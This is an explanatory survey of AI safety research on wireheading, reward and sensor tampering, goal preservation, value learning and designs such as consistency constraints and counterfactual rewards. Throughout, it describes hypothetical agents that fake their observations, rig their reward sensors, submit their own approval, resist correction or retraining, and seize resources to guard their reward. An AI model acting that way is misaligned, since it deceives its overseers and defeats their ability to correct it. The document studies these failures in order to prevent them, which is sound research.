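The results for both designs rest on assumptions that, according to Everitt and colleagues, would be easy to miss without drawing the diagrams. Omohundro had already found exceptions to goal preservation, and in two of them, one of these assumptions fails.

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through what the agent does. If others can read the code, the agent may gain by changing it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even at its own expense, and then shows the new function to its opponents to deter them.
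- **The reward function carries no information about the world.** A TI-considering agent might otherwise tamper with its function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could tell it something useful. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, as long as they plan as though they will never see their later reward functions.
- **The reward function rates states of the world and takes no account of what the reward function itself will be.** Omohundro's counterexample is a utility function that measures how long the utility function stored in the agent has the value zero. The best way to satisfy it is to overwrite it. A goal that penalized self-modification would also break this assumption, although it would push the agent the other way.

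Omohundro thinks his example of a self-referring function is too obscure for anyone to build. The privacy assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because the people who run an agent can usually inspect it and may decide what to do with it based on what they find. An agent with a bad goal could then have a reason, under that goal, to replace it with one its inspectors would prefer. Everitt and colleagues recommend judging case by case how far the assumptions hold.

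### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly. It would be natural to expect a nearly perfect agent to be nearly as safe, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that this is false. They consider an agent whose choices at the start may fall short of the best possible value by a small amount ε. If it can modify itself, the value it loses from step *t* onwards can be as large as

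ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>

until there is nothing left to lose. With γ = 0.9, the most that any agent can obtain is 10. An agent with ε = 0.01 could lose about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and everything after 66.

Discounting causes this deterioration. At the first step, the agent gives anything 66 steps away less than a thousandth of its full weight. A successor that will ruin everything at that point looks only 0.01 worse than the best one, which is within the agent's margin of error, so the agent can choose it. The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the faster it can deteriorate.

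Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 in the same example. The loss doesn't grow over time because the agent never adopts a successor it judges to be worse, so its errors stay the same size. Tětek and colleagues found the same for wrong beliefs about the environment and for a wrong discount factor.

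These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will decay like this. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent, and they treat their result as a reason for more research on corrigibility. An imperfect agent may need outside correction to keep its goal from drifting, but it has a reason to resist any correction of that goal as long as it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal.

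The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers systems that revise themselves repeatedly, some of them built on language models. It classes the theorems on goal preservation as conditional results about idealized agents. A revised system may accept changes that the earlier version would have rejected, so a guarantee for one version has to be checked again for the next. The survey cites experiments on whether alignment survives such updates, but they test only a limited number of updates, and it treats longer sequences as an open question.

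It is also not entirely clear what it means for such a system to keep its goal. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) argues that if a system can edit both its evaluation criteria and the tests that would identify a later version as the same system, then whether a later version is the same system depends on which features one chooses to hold fixed. Theorem 16 avoids this problem because its agent always has the original utility function available for comparison. Tětek and colleagues raise a related problem for agents that are part of their environment. If the line between the agent and the world is unclear, self-modification may have no clear definition either.

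Correction can also fail when an agent neither changes its goal nor resists being corrected. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) looks at agents that can change what they can represent, how they update on new information, and which self-modifications they accept. Each change may improve short-term performance, but together they can leave the agent unable to generalize from limited feedback. People then keep correcting the agent, with less and less effect.

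## What if the agent deceives its own senses instead of changing its goal?

A chess agent that would never rewrite its goal could still tape a picture of a won position over its camera. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what its goal is about. Ring and Orseau gave the delusion box to both a reward-driven agent and an agent that has a goal but receives no reward, and they argued that both would use it.

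### Goals about observations

This goal-seeking agent scores 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent tries to reach its goal quickly. It judges whether it has succeeded only from its observations. In the chess room, its goal might be a series of photographs that ends with the opponent's king in checkmate.

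Let *m* be the number of photographs in the shortest series that would count as a win, and *n* the number of steps that a real win would take. If there is a delusion box, the agent can program it to output the *m* photographs. Trying this is worth at least

P × 2<sup>−m</sup>

where *P* is again the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Playing properly is worth at most 2<sup>−n</sup>, with or without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

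P > 2<sup>m−n</sup>

With m = 3 and n = 10, *P* only has to exceed 1/128, or about 0.8%. For the reward-driven agent, the threshold was never below 50%.

Most of that gap comes from how steeply the agent discounts delayed outcomes. If each step of delay took away 10% of the value instead of half, the condition would be *P* > 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. If the shortest fake took as long as a real win, *P* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The argument works best for long tasks that would look finished after a few observations.

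Unlike the reward-driven agent, the goal-seeking agent has to overwrite the photographs themselves, which blinds it. Being blind is dangerous if something in the room can damage its code. Ring and Orseau think the agent would then either pursue its goal for real or first find a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

They also describe a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as it can about its environment. It is the only one of their four learning agents that avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from outputs it chose itself. Hibbard considers this goal too specialized to be a general remedy. Still, the example suggests that an agent has a reason to leave its senses alone if its goal requires information from the world.

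### Scoring the whole history

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed agents called *observation-utility maximizers*. Like Ring and Orseau, Dewey expected reward-driven agents to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. An observation-utility maximizer predicts the whole history of actions and observations that each plan would lead to, and scores that history with its own utility function instead of receiving a reward. This is a form of current-goal evaluation, so the agent gains nothing by changing the function.

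False observations could still be a problem. The LessWrong post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* discusses a version of AIXI with the same kind of utility function, and objects that the function still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent shows how this can go wrong, since its goal is also a function of its history.

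But its goal ignores the actions, which make up half of that history. If the robot arm reached for the tape just before the photographs began to show a won position, the history records that movement. A utility function that took actions into account could score such a history at 0.

Everitt and colleagues examined this idea in 2021 under the name *history-based rewards*. They used a variant of their grid world with rocks and diamonds in which the agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to part of a camera lens. A fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the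 goal area.

A history-based reward function can prevent this by giving reward only if the agent takes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops, which puts the real diamond in the goal area. Claim 7 in the paper generalizes this to any task that a fixed rule for choosing actions reliably performs. For any such task, some history-based reward function avoids input tampering, because it can give reward only while the agent follows that rule.

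The claim establishes that such a function exists but gives no way to find a useful one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who knew the right rule could program the agent to follow it and skip the reward. Designers want a function that recognizes a finished task however the agent completed it, and such a function would have to infer from the history which observations to trust. History-based rewards also don't protect against reward function tampering, since a function can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it, so Everitt and colleagues would combine them with current-goal evaluation.

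### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Hibbard proposed scoring what the agent believes about the world. He arrived at this idea by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental picture of them. A film could show him false events without changing that picture, because he knew it was make-believe.

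An agent with a *model-based utility function* works in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment, choosing the program that best explains its actions and observations so far, with a preference for short programs. Then it computes its utility from that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the model, and *z* is one way the hidden parts of the world might have developed. The agent scores each possible *z* and weights the score by the probability *q* assigns to that *z* given *h*. If the chess agent has taped the photograph over the camera, *h* includes the taping, so an accurate model will treat the photograph as worthless evidence about the board.

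Hibbard's simplest example has a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then its next value is random. The agent has to predict the value one step ahead, and it can also overwrite its own observation with any value. The agent chooses to keep watching the variable because it will then be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average accuracy of 0.875. If it overwrote its observations, it would lose track of the variable and could only guess, with an accuracy of 0.5.

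An agent in the same world with a goal about its observations would deceive its own senses instead. It could write its own prediction into its next observation and be "right" every time.

| What the prediction has to match | Keep watching | Overwrite observations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

To have a goal of the second kind, the agent must learn that the variable and the observation are different. It can learn this by overwriting the observation for a step or two. When it stops, the observation returns to its earlier value, so that value must have been stored somewhere else.

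In his other example, the agent never sees the variable it cares about. Three variables normally follow a repeating seven-step pattern, and the agent sees two of them and has to name the third. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. A blinded agent could keep counting through the pattern, but after 69 steps the chance of no break would be only about 50%.

The proof depends on that 1%. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would place no extra value on its observations. It would have no reason to overwrite them, but nothing would stop it from doing so by accident. Hibbard also says that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

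Hibbard returned to the subject in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). For a reward-driven agent, the delusion box corresponds exactly to the wire in the rat's brain. Hibbard thinks the box is also the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without reward, which have no such wire. If he is right, an agent that declines the box is declining to wirehead.

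The note also compares the agent's choice to its writer's own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict: he predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his family. That example is about keeping a goal, since the drug would change what he wants, so the film is the closer parallel to a taped camera.

Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler and worse failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer for ordinary mistakes, but a weaker one for errors that make the agent's plans look better than they are. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted utility will tend to pick plans that its model overrates. If an error in the model made taping the camera look like winning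 the game, the search could well find that plan.

### Goals that favor delusion

A goal defined over the agent's model can still be about the wrong part of the model, which includes the camera and the tape as well as the chessboard. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into the delusion, meaning whatever the agent has done to its own sensors, and the *inner state*, which is everything else. They prove that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function depends only on the inner state. When the agent compares two actions, the condition of its sensors drops out of the sum, leaving only the actions' effects on the rest of the world.

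This is a more general reason than the one in Hibbard's examples, because it doesn't require the agent to need any information. (Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument covers both.)

The condition is necessary, as they show with a utility function that breaks it:

u(s) = d<sub>s</sub>(u′(s))

Here *u′* gives the verdict of an honest referee, and *d<sub>s</sub>* is what the sensors do to that verdict in state *s*. The function describes a state of the world, so an agent that maximizes it counts as goal-directed. But its value is highest in a state where a sensor always reports a win. Like an agent that plays for checkmate, an agent with this goal would tape over the camera because doing so helps achieve its goal.

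Nobody would deliberately give a chess agent such a goal. The risk arises when the agent must infer its goal from the rewards it receives, because this goal fits every reward the agent will ever see, whether or not its sensors are working. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might initially give such goals so little weight that they never matter.

They also show that a small violation does little harm. If the condition of the sensors can shift the utility of a state by at most 0.01, tampering can't make a plan look more than 0.01 better. Such a utility function can be built by treating the agent's description of the world as a long string of bits, applying one small rule to every short stretch of it, and adding up the results. A delusion that occupies only a few bits then has little influence on the total. This works only if the string is laid out roughly like the world and people care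 about all parts of the world about equally. The goal of increasing the number of happy people might meet these conditions, but the goal of winning on one particular chessboard does not.

### Writing a goal for a model that keeps changing

A designer can give a chess agent its model and write the goal in the model's terms. An agent in the physical world has to learn its model, so the designer must write the goal before the model exists. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions to match against the model it learns. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" might come with a name, an address and photographs, which the agent would use to find John Smith in its model. If the description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. The description might also match more than one thing. Hibbard leaves the matching to other research. If nobody can read the model,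 the designers may also be unable to check what the description matched.

Even a correct match between an agent's goal and its model may not last. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model with a better one in which its old goal has no clear meaning. Suppose a chess agent's first model contains pieces and squares, and its goal is a certain arrangement of them. If its next model contains only atoms, nothing in it is labeled "king". The agent can't plan toward the goal until it has settled which arrangements of atoms count as the old position. An agent that never replaced its model would avoid this problem, but it would have to describe everything it discovered in terms of pieces and squares.

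Everitt and colleagues found that changing the agent's model can also change what the agent tries to do. They call Hibbard's approach *belief-based rewards*, because the reward function's input is the agent's internal summary of its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from the first model to the second but keeps the same reward function, the function will encourage the opposite behavior, even though the world hasn't changed.

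An agent that takes future changes to its model into account when it plans may have a reason to preserve its current model (Claim 8), which could mean resisting further training. (It could also accept a new model and adjust its reward function to match.) An agent that plans as though it will always use its current model has no reason to influence its later ones (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

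Claim 9 is the more encouraging result, but Everitt and colleagues attach two conditions to it before they will say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering:

- **The reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly.** Otherwise the agent could earn reward by getting into a state of belief that the function misinterprets. Since the agent doesn't tamper with its model, its beliefs keep a stable relationship to the world, so somebody could in principle learn to read them.
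- **The beliefs have to include whether the task is done.** Training a model to predict observations gives it no reason to keep track of anything that no future observation could reveal.

The grid world meets the second condition. The agent's view starts out clear, and the agent can clear it again after adding fake diamonds. To predict what the agent would see after clearing its view, the model has to keep track of the real diamonds even while fakes fill the view. If the agent had permanently destroyed its camera, predicting what it would see would not require keeping track of the board.

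The paper's diagrams don't show how to train a network whose beliefs a reward function can read, and Everitt and colleagues leave that to experiments. They also point out that when the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep it clear, because it needs the view to act well. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent loses no information by taping over it. Under an ordinary reward, a separate camera therefore makes tampering more attractive.

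### Pointing at the world

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski argues that agents like Dewey's solve only the "easy problem of wireheading". These agents have no incentive to manipulate the part of themselves that scores their plans. But if that part measures how much people like a plan, the agent may be able to manipulate the measure instead, which Demski calls the hard problem. He then looks for the same pattern in goals about the environment.

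Its example is a system that learns from labeled examples what it means to build a bridge. If it learns to classify observations, it could satisfy its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its trainers could add an example of a television in front of the camera, labeled as a failure. They could do the same for other tricks, but they couldn't think of them all, especially if the rest of the system kept learning after the classifier was finished.

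Suppose instead that the system learns a model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, and that the classifier takes the model's state as its input. A new trick with a screen should then fail, because no bridge gets built in the model. This design could also resolve de Blanc's crisis, since the system can relearn the classifier from the original examples whenever the model changes.

But the examples fit another goal at least as well. People labeled them, so "the situations that people labeled as bridge-building for this system" matches every label, including any wrong ones. The trainers can't rule out this goal by adding another example, because whatever label they give it will fit this goal too. To separate the two goals, they would need a bridge that they had labeled as both a success and a failure.

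A commenter on the post was frustrated that the approach has no guarantee, and suggested that a better account of reference might rescue it. Demski shared the intuition that there should be some way to tell the system what mistake it was making, but thought people would have to change how they give feedback to fix such failures. Another commenter asked whether the problem was a kind of overfitting, as when a system that learned to play the piano in a green room concludes that the room has to be green. The same commenter pointed out that sensory data taking a certain form is itself a physical event, so a model-based system could still learn a goal about its own senses. Such a goal is the function from Everitt and Hutter's appendix, but learned from examples.

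Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses about the goal as well as its examples. They might classify invented cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world with nobody to label anything. Only the intended goal would count that as a bridge. This would require the system to explain its model in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in its own right.

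People may also overlook what matters in the cases they are shown. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important enough to show, the person will probably rank that world about as highly as one without it, despite caring a great deal about the difference.

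Demski later wrote a post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, to clarify several related issues that readers were confusing. The issue in Wentworth's title is that human values concern hidden variables in people's own models of the world. Hibbard cares how his dogs actually are, even though he can't see them from his desk, and a false belief that they are happy would not satisfy him. For an AI to share that goal, its model would need something that corresponds to the dogs' happiness as Hibbard understands it, and a model trained only to predict observations may not contain this.

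## Can an agent learn its goal from rewards without coming to want the rewards?

A designer who can't write down a goal may still recognize a good result and reward it. In *value learning*, the agent assumes that its designer has a goal in mind, treats each reward as evidence about that goal, and tries to achieve it. A faked reward should be useless to such an agent because it contains no information about what the designer wants. Whether the agent will treat it as useless depends on how it draws conclusions from rewards.

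### Judging a plan by a goal not yet learned

Current-goal evaluation doesn't suit a value learner. The online post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who could be at work or somewhere else. The drone can find out which with a little effort. Its current goal is divided between the two places, so by that goal neither destination is better and finding out isn't worth the effort. To deliver the sandwich sensibly, the drone has to judge its plans by the goal it will have once it knows where the person is.

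This is risky, because judging plans by a later goal led the hedonistic chess agent to set its utility function to "return 1". A value learner can't simply choose an easy goal, since its goal has to follow from the evidence, but it may be able to influence that evidence. Armstrong describes an agent that avoids asking a question about its values, or asks it in a way it expects to change the answer.

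### Value reinforcement learning

In the paper that uses the chess room as its example, Everitt and Hutter worked out a precise version of this idea, which they call *value reinforcement learning*. Their agent takes one action and receives one reward. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent then receives reward *r*. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability close to 1.
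- C is about what the designer wants. C(u) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function. Adding up the probabilities of all the functions that give state *s* a utility of *r* produces C(r | s), the probability that an honest referee would pay *r* there.

When a reward *r* arrives in state *s*, the agent rules out every utility function that gives *s* some other value. The remaining functions become more probable in proportion, and their new probabilities are C(u | s, r). The value of an action is

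V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

For every state and reward that might follow, the agent works out what it would then believe about the goal and scores the state according to that belief.

By itself, this formula is equivalent to the one for a reward-driven agent. After a reward of *r*, only functions that score the state at *r* are left, so their average score is *r*, whatever their probabilities. The last two terms therefore add up to *r*, and the formula becomes Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.

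Everitt and Hutter show what goes wrong with a chess agent that is considering two possible goals. Its game can end in a loss or a neutral result.

| Possible goal | Probability | Utility of a neutral result | Utility of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u<sub>1</sub> (the true goal) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. Only u<sub>2</sub> gives a loss a utility of 1, so the agent would then be certain that u<sub>2</sub> was the true goal, which it would have fully achieved. This plan is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 under both goals, so the agent loses on purpose and fakes the reward. It still cares about the board, but it has arranged the evidence to favor a goal that is easier to satisfy.

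### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the missing rule with the example of looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the door breaks this rule, because the person knows in advance that they will see milk. Armstrong had proposed a similar rule, called "conservation of expected ethics", for agents that learn values.

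In value reinforcement learning, the rule becomes a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every possible reward,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent may take an action only if B, the probability it assigns to seeing each reward, equals C, the probability implied by its beliefs about the goal. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two agree when the sensor works. If the agent loses on purpose with the sensor stuck at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 but C gives it only 1/3, so the constraint rules this action out.

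| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral result, working sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, working sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | not allowed |

The −1/3 is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, the utility of a loss averaged over both goals. More generally, Theorem 14 in the paper shows that the value of any permitted action reduces to Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), which no longer contains the reward. The agent therefore has no more incentive to fake its reward than a goal-directed agent does, but it still learns, because the reward it actually receives changes its beliefs about the goal.

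If the agent were given the reduced formula without the constraint, each lesson in a longer task would change its goal. It would therefore have a reason to avoid the lessons, like the realistic agents that resist correction. The constrained agent has no such reason, because it scores each outcome by what it will believe afterwards.

The constraint only requires the agent to compare two of its own predictions. This is attractive because nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering, or find out from the agent's internal model whether it has altered its sensor.

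Some tampering still passes the check. After a neutral result, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because the reward would be 0 under both goals anyway. Everitt and Hutter say that sensor, and one that swaps 1 and −1, are also permitted after a loss, but this doesn't fit their own definition. With odds of 2 to 1 in favor of u<sub>1</sub>, the agent expects a swapped sensor to report 1 with probability 2/3, but C allows only 1/3. The slip doesn't affect the theorem. More generally, they argue that tampering that passes the check usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain would be unlikely to make.

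They also tested the design in a toy world with 20 states. Each state combined one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The agent could go straight to any state, and there were ten possible goals. The reward-driven agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3, the highest reward available. The constrained agent chose among the permitted states, which under most settings were only those with a working sensor.

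The constrained agent first had to work out C. Everitt and Hutter gave it two states in which the sensor was known to work. In such a state B and C must agree, so the rewards that B predicts give equations for the probabilities of the goals. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten goals. A designer might do something similar by running an agent in a laboratory where the sensors are known to work.

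With a realistic range of goals, there may be no C that matches B exactly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the constraint works when the match is approximate. They also assume that at least one action always passes the check. Their proof covers a single action and a single reward, but most of the worrying plans in earlier examples, such as faking a win and then guarding the fake, take many steps.

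### Learning the wrong goal without tampering

An agent that doesn't want to fake evidence can still believe false evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in worlds where each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the cake reward is false and the shower reward is real.

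If any reward could be false in any way, no agent could do well in the worst case, because the observed rewards would have no connection to the true ones. Every agent's worst-case loss would be at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states have false rewards, most states are fairly good, and the agent can reach any state and stay there.

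They then compared an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that tries to maximize true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it. Both can do almost as badly as possible. If *n* states might have false rewards, either agent can fall short of the best possible result by 1 − 1/n per step, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. With 20 such states, the shortfall can be 0.95 per step.

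The second agent fails because it can't tell from its observations which states to distrust. After exploring, it settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a state with a false reward may show exactly that value. The consistency constraint doesn't prevent this, because the agent never planned to be misled.

Feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in does help. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. A person in the kitchen, away from the water, can tell the robot what standing in the shower is worth. Suppose at most *q* states distort the feedback the agent receives in them. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can get feedback about that state from more than 2*q* states, because the accurate reports will outnumber the false ones. Feedback from one state that is certain to be safe, such as the laboratory,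 is also enough.

Ordinary rewards meet this condition only if all of them are accurate, because the agent learns what a state is worth only by being in it. Stories about what people value can meet it, and so can careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe place. But the limit on *q* is a strong assumption for a capable agent. For example, tape on a camera that the robot carries would distort what it learns in every room.

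Learning a goal by watching what people do, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, falls in between. Some researchers had argued that an agent that learns this way would never wirehead, because it treats what it sees only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two places, A and B. A person's choices affect what happens only in B, and there the agent always sees the person choose to stay. Either the person likes B or the agent misperceives what people do there, and nothing the agent could observe in A would tell it which. If it considers misperception less likely, it will stay in B forever, even if the person hates it there. Everitt and colleagues note that this example had to be much more contrived than the equivalent one for rewards, so such agents may be less vulnerable.

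### What became of the constraint

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a technical report, restates the constraint as a "corruption test". In the report's setup, the agent acts over many steps, and a separate module, the *reward predictor*, learns from human feedback and gives the agent its rewards. A hypothetical AI that manages a city shows why a test might be necessary. It learns from feedback that residents submit on a website, discovers that it can submit feedback itself, and soon submits approval of everything it does.

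The test compares the probability the predictor now assigns to each possible goal with the probability the agent expects it to assign after the agent carries out a plan. The agent may follow the plan only if the two are equal for every goal. The city's AI would fail this test because it can foresee that its own submissions will make the predictor more confident in a goal under which its actions count as good.

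But the test can also forbid honest learning. Suppose the agent in the grid world already knows that the user wants diamonds, and the predictor doesn't. Meeting the user would then move the predictor's beliefs in a direction the agent can foresee, just as a forged message would. If the feedback is going to arrive whatever the agent does, no plan passes. The report mentions a partial remedy by Armstrong and others, which compares what the predictor would come to believe under each plan with what it would come to believe under some default behavior.

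An agent doesn't need the test if its predictor is part of its own reasoning. If its beliefs are coherent, it can't expect to change them in a particular direction, because it would know that evidence it had forged was uninformative. The original chess agent could be fooled because C didn't use the information about the sensor in B. Everitt and Hutter expect that combining the two would require a lot of computation.

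The difficulty from 2017 remains. The report repeats that an agent whose feedback consists only of rewards can't tell a good situation from a bad one that gives a false reward. Both the constrained agent and the unified one would need decoupled feedback to learn the right goal, and how much they would need is an open question.

### Direct learning and the counterfactual reward function

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, which replaced the 2018 report, Everitt and colleagues describe two agents that can plan for changes to their reward function without resisting or causing them.

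A *direct learning* agent tries to satisfy the reward function the user intends. It doesn't know what that function is, so it uses everything the user tells it as evidence about it. No action can change what the user intends, so the agent can't tamper with its goal. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy. It would not learn from a source it knew to be unreliable.

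The difficulty is that someone has to specify how probable each piece of feedback would be under each possible goal. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the goal. One proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. That assumption would mislead the agent if it had tampered with the feedback, since tampered feedback needn't reflect anyone's rational choices. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter considered a similar agent, which would maximize the honest referee's reward and treat the observed reward as a possibly distorted report of it. They thought this would probably solve wireheading, but feared that specifying the distortions would be too hard in most cases.

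The second design uses a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe course of action, and maximizes that function without having to follow the course itself. Suppose the safe course in the grid world is to go to the user and stay there. The agent has learned how the user makes corrections, so it predicts that the safe course would have led to a reward function that favors diamonds, and it collects diamonds. Walking around the user or stepping on the value tiles would not change this function, because neither affects what would have happened on the safe course.

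This design doesn't require anyone to specify how feedback relates to the goal. The agent only has to learn how its reward function changes in response to events, which it can observe. But it may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it on the safe course. The 2018 report adds that the agent can't ask for the information it needs, and can get it only if the safe course would have produced it.

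Under assumptions much like those for current-goal evaluation, Everitt and colleagues show that neither agent has any reason to influence its feedback or its reward function except to make it more informative. In direct learning, that means more informative about the intended goal. In the other design, it means more informative about what the reward function would have been. This is usually welcome, because an agent that is unsure what people want should try to find out. But the guarantee covers which goal the agent learns and does not limit the methods it uses to learn faster, so the agent could forcibly interrogate the user.

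### Rewarding the outcome or the sending of the reward

All these designs need the agent to interpret its rewards or other feedback correctly. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent may misinterpret them. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that what they liked was sending the reward, and no observation can disprove that conclusion. Everitt and Hutter's goal that fits every reward, faked or not, poses the same problem.

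In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent might believe that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well, as they did for AIXI and the programmers' button. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will give up the hypothesis its designers wanted it to have.

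Whether an agent would get this far depends on four assumptions:

- It can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it would have to work out within a few rounds what each game rewards. An agent with one narrow task could perform well without any such hypotheses.
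- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what information is worth. With only five rewards left and one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other, a test would be pointless. With a long future and two plausible hypotheses, a cheap test is worthwhile. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that reason like this, but has also designed one that doesn't.
- It doesn't start out strongly biased toward the intended hypothesis. Cohen thinks that this fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that evaluates chess games. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the second kind of hypothesis at little extra cost.
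- Testing is cheap. A sheet of paper costs almost nothing, whereas a program that can only move chess pieces would struggle to run any test. The assumption is also weaker for an agent that expects people to notice the paper and switch it off.

These assumptions seem reasonable for a capable agent with varied work in the physical world, and they exclude many narrower systems. Alone, they imply only that the agent would want the camera to see a high number. Cohen's fifth assumption is that taking over the world is possible. An agent that could take over would use all available resources to keep control of the number, even guarding against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food.

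One of the podcast's hosts objected that an agent capable of building comet defenses could more easily edit its own code. Cohen replied that an agent that had only set a number in its own memory would still expect people to shut it down the next day. An agent already sure of getting the maximum reward would also have little reason to risk altering its own computer. The host still thought that changing a line of code would take much less skill than a takeover. Even if the host is right and the agent edits its code before attempting a takeover, it would still have a reason to guard the edited number, as Ring and Orseau's agent guards its delusion box.

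The other host suggested holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that if the designers signal this by pressing a button, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Demski's bridge-building system could get around its trainers' extra examples in the same way. Cohen conceded that enough such complications might make the unwanted hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and would like to see researchers try it.

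The paper test seems less conclusive for a direct learning agent. Such an agent could also believe that people care about the number on the box and that the paper made the reward false. This explanation fits the test result just as well, so the test doesn't rule out the intended goal. But as the 2017 results imply, rewards alone can't show that this goal is the right one either, and the agent's choice will depend on what its designers told it about how rewards relate to goals.

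The consistency constraint would forbid the test if the agent knew that the reward would match the paper, because the agent would then be more certain of the reward than of the goal. But if it was as unsure about the reward as about the goal, its two predictions could agree, and the constraint would allow the test.

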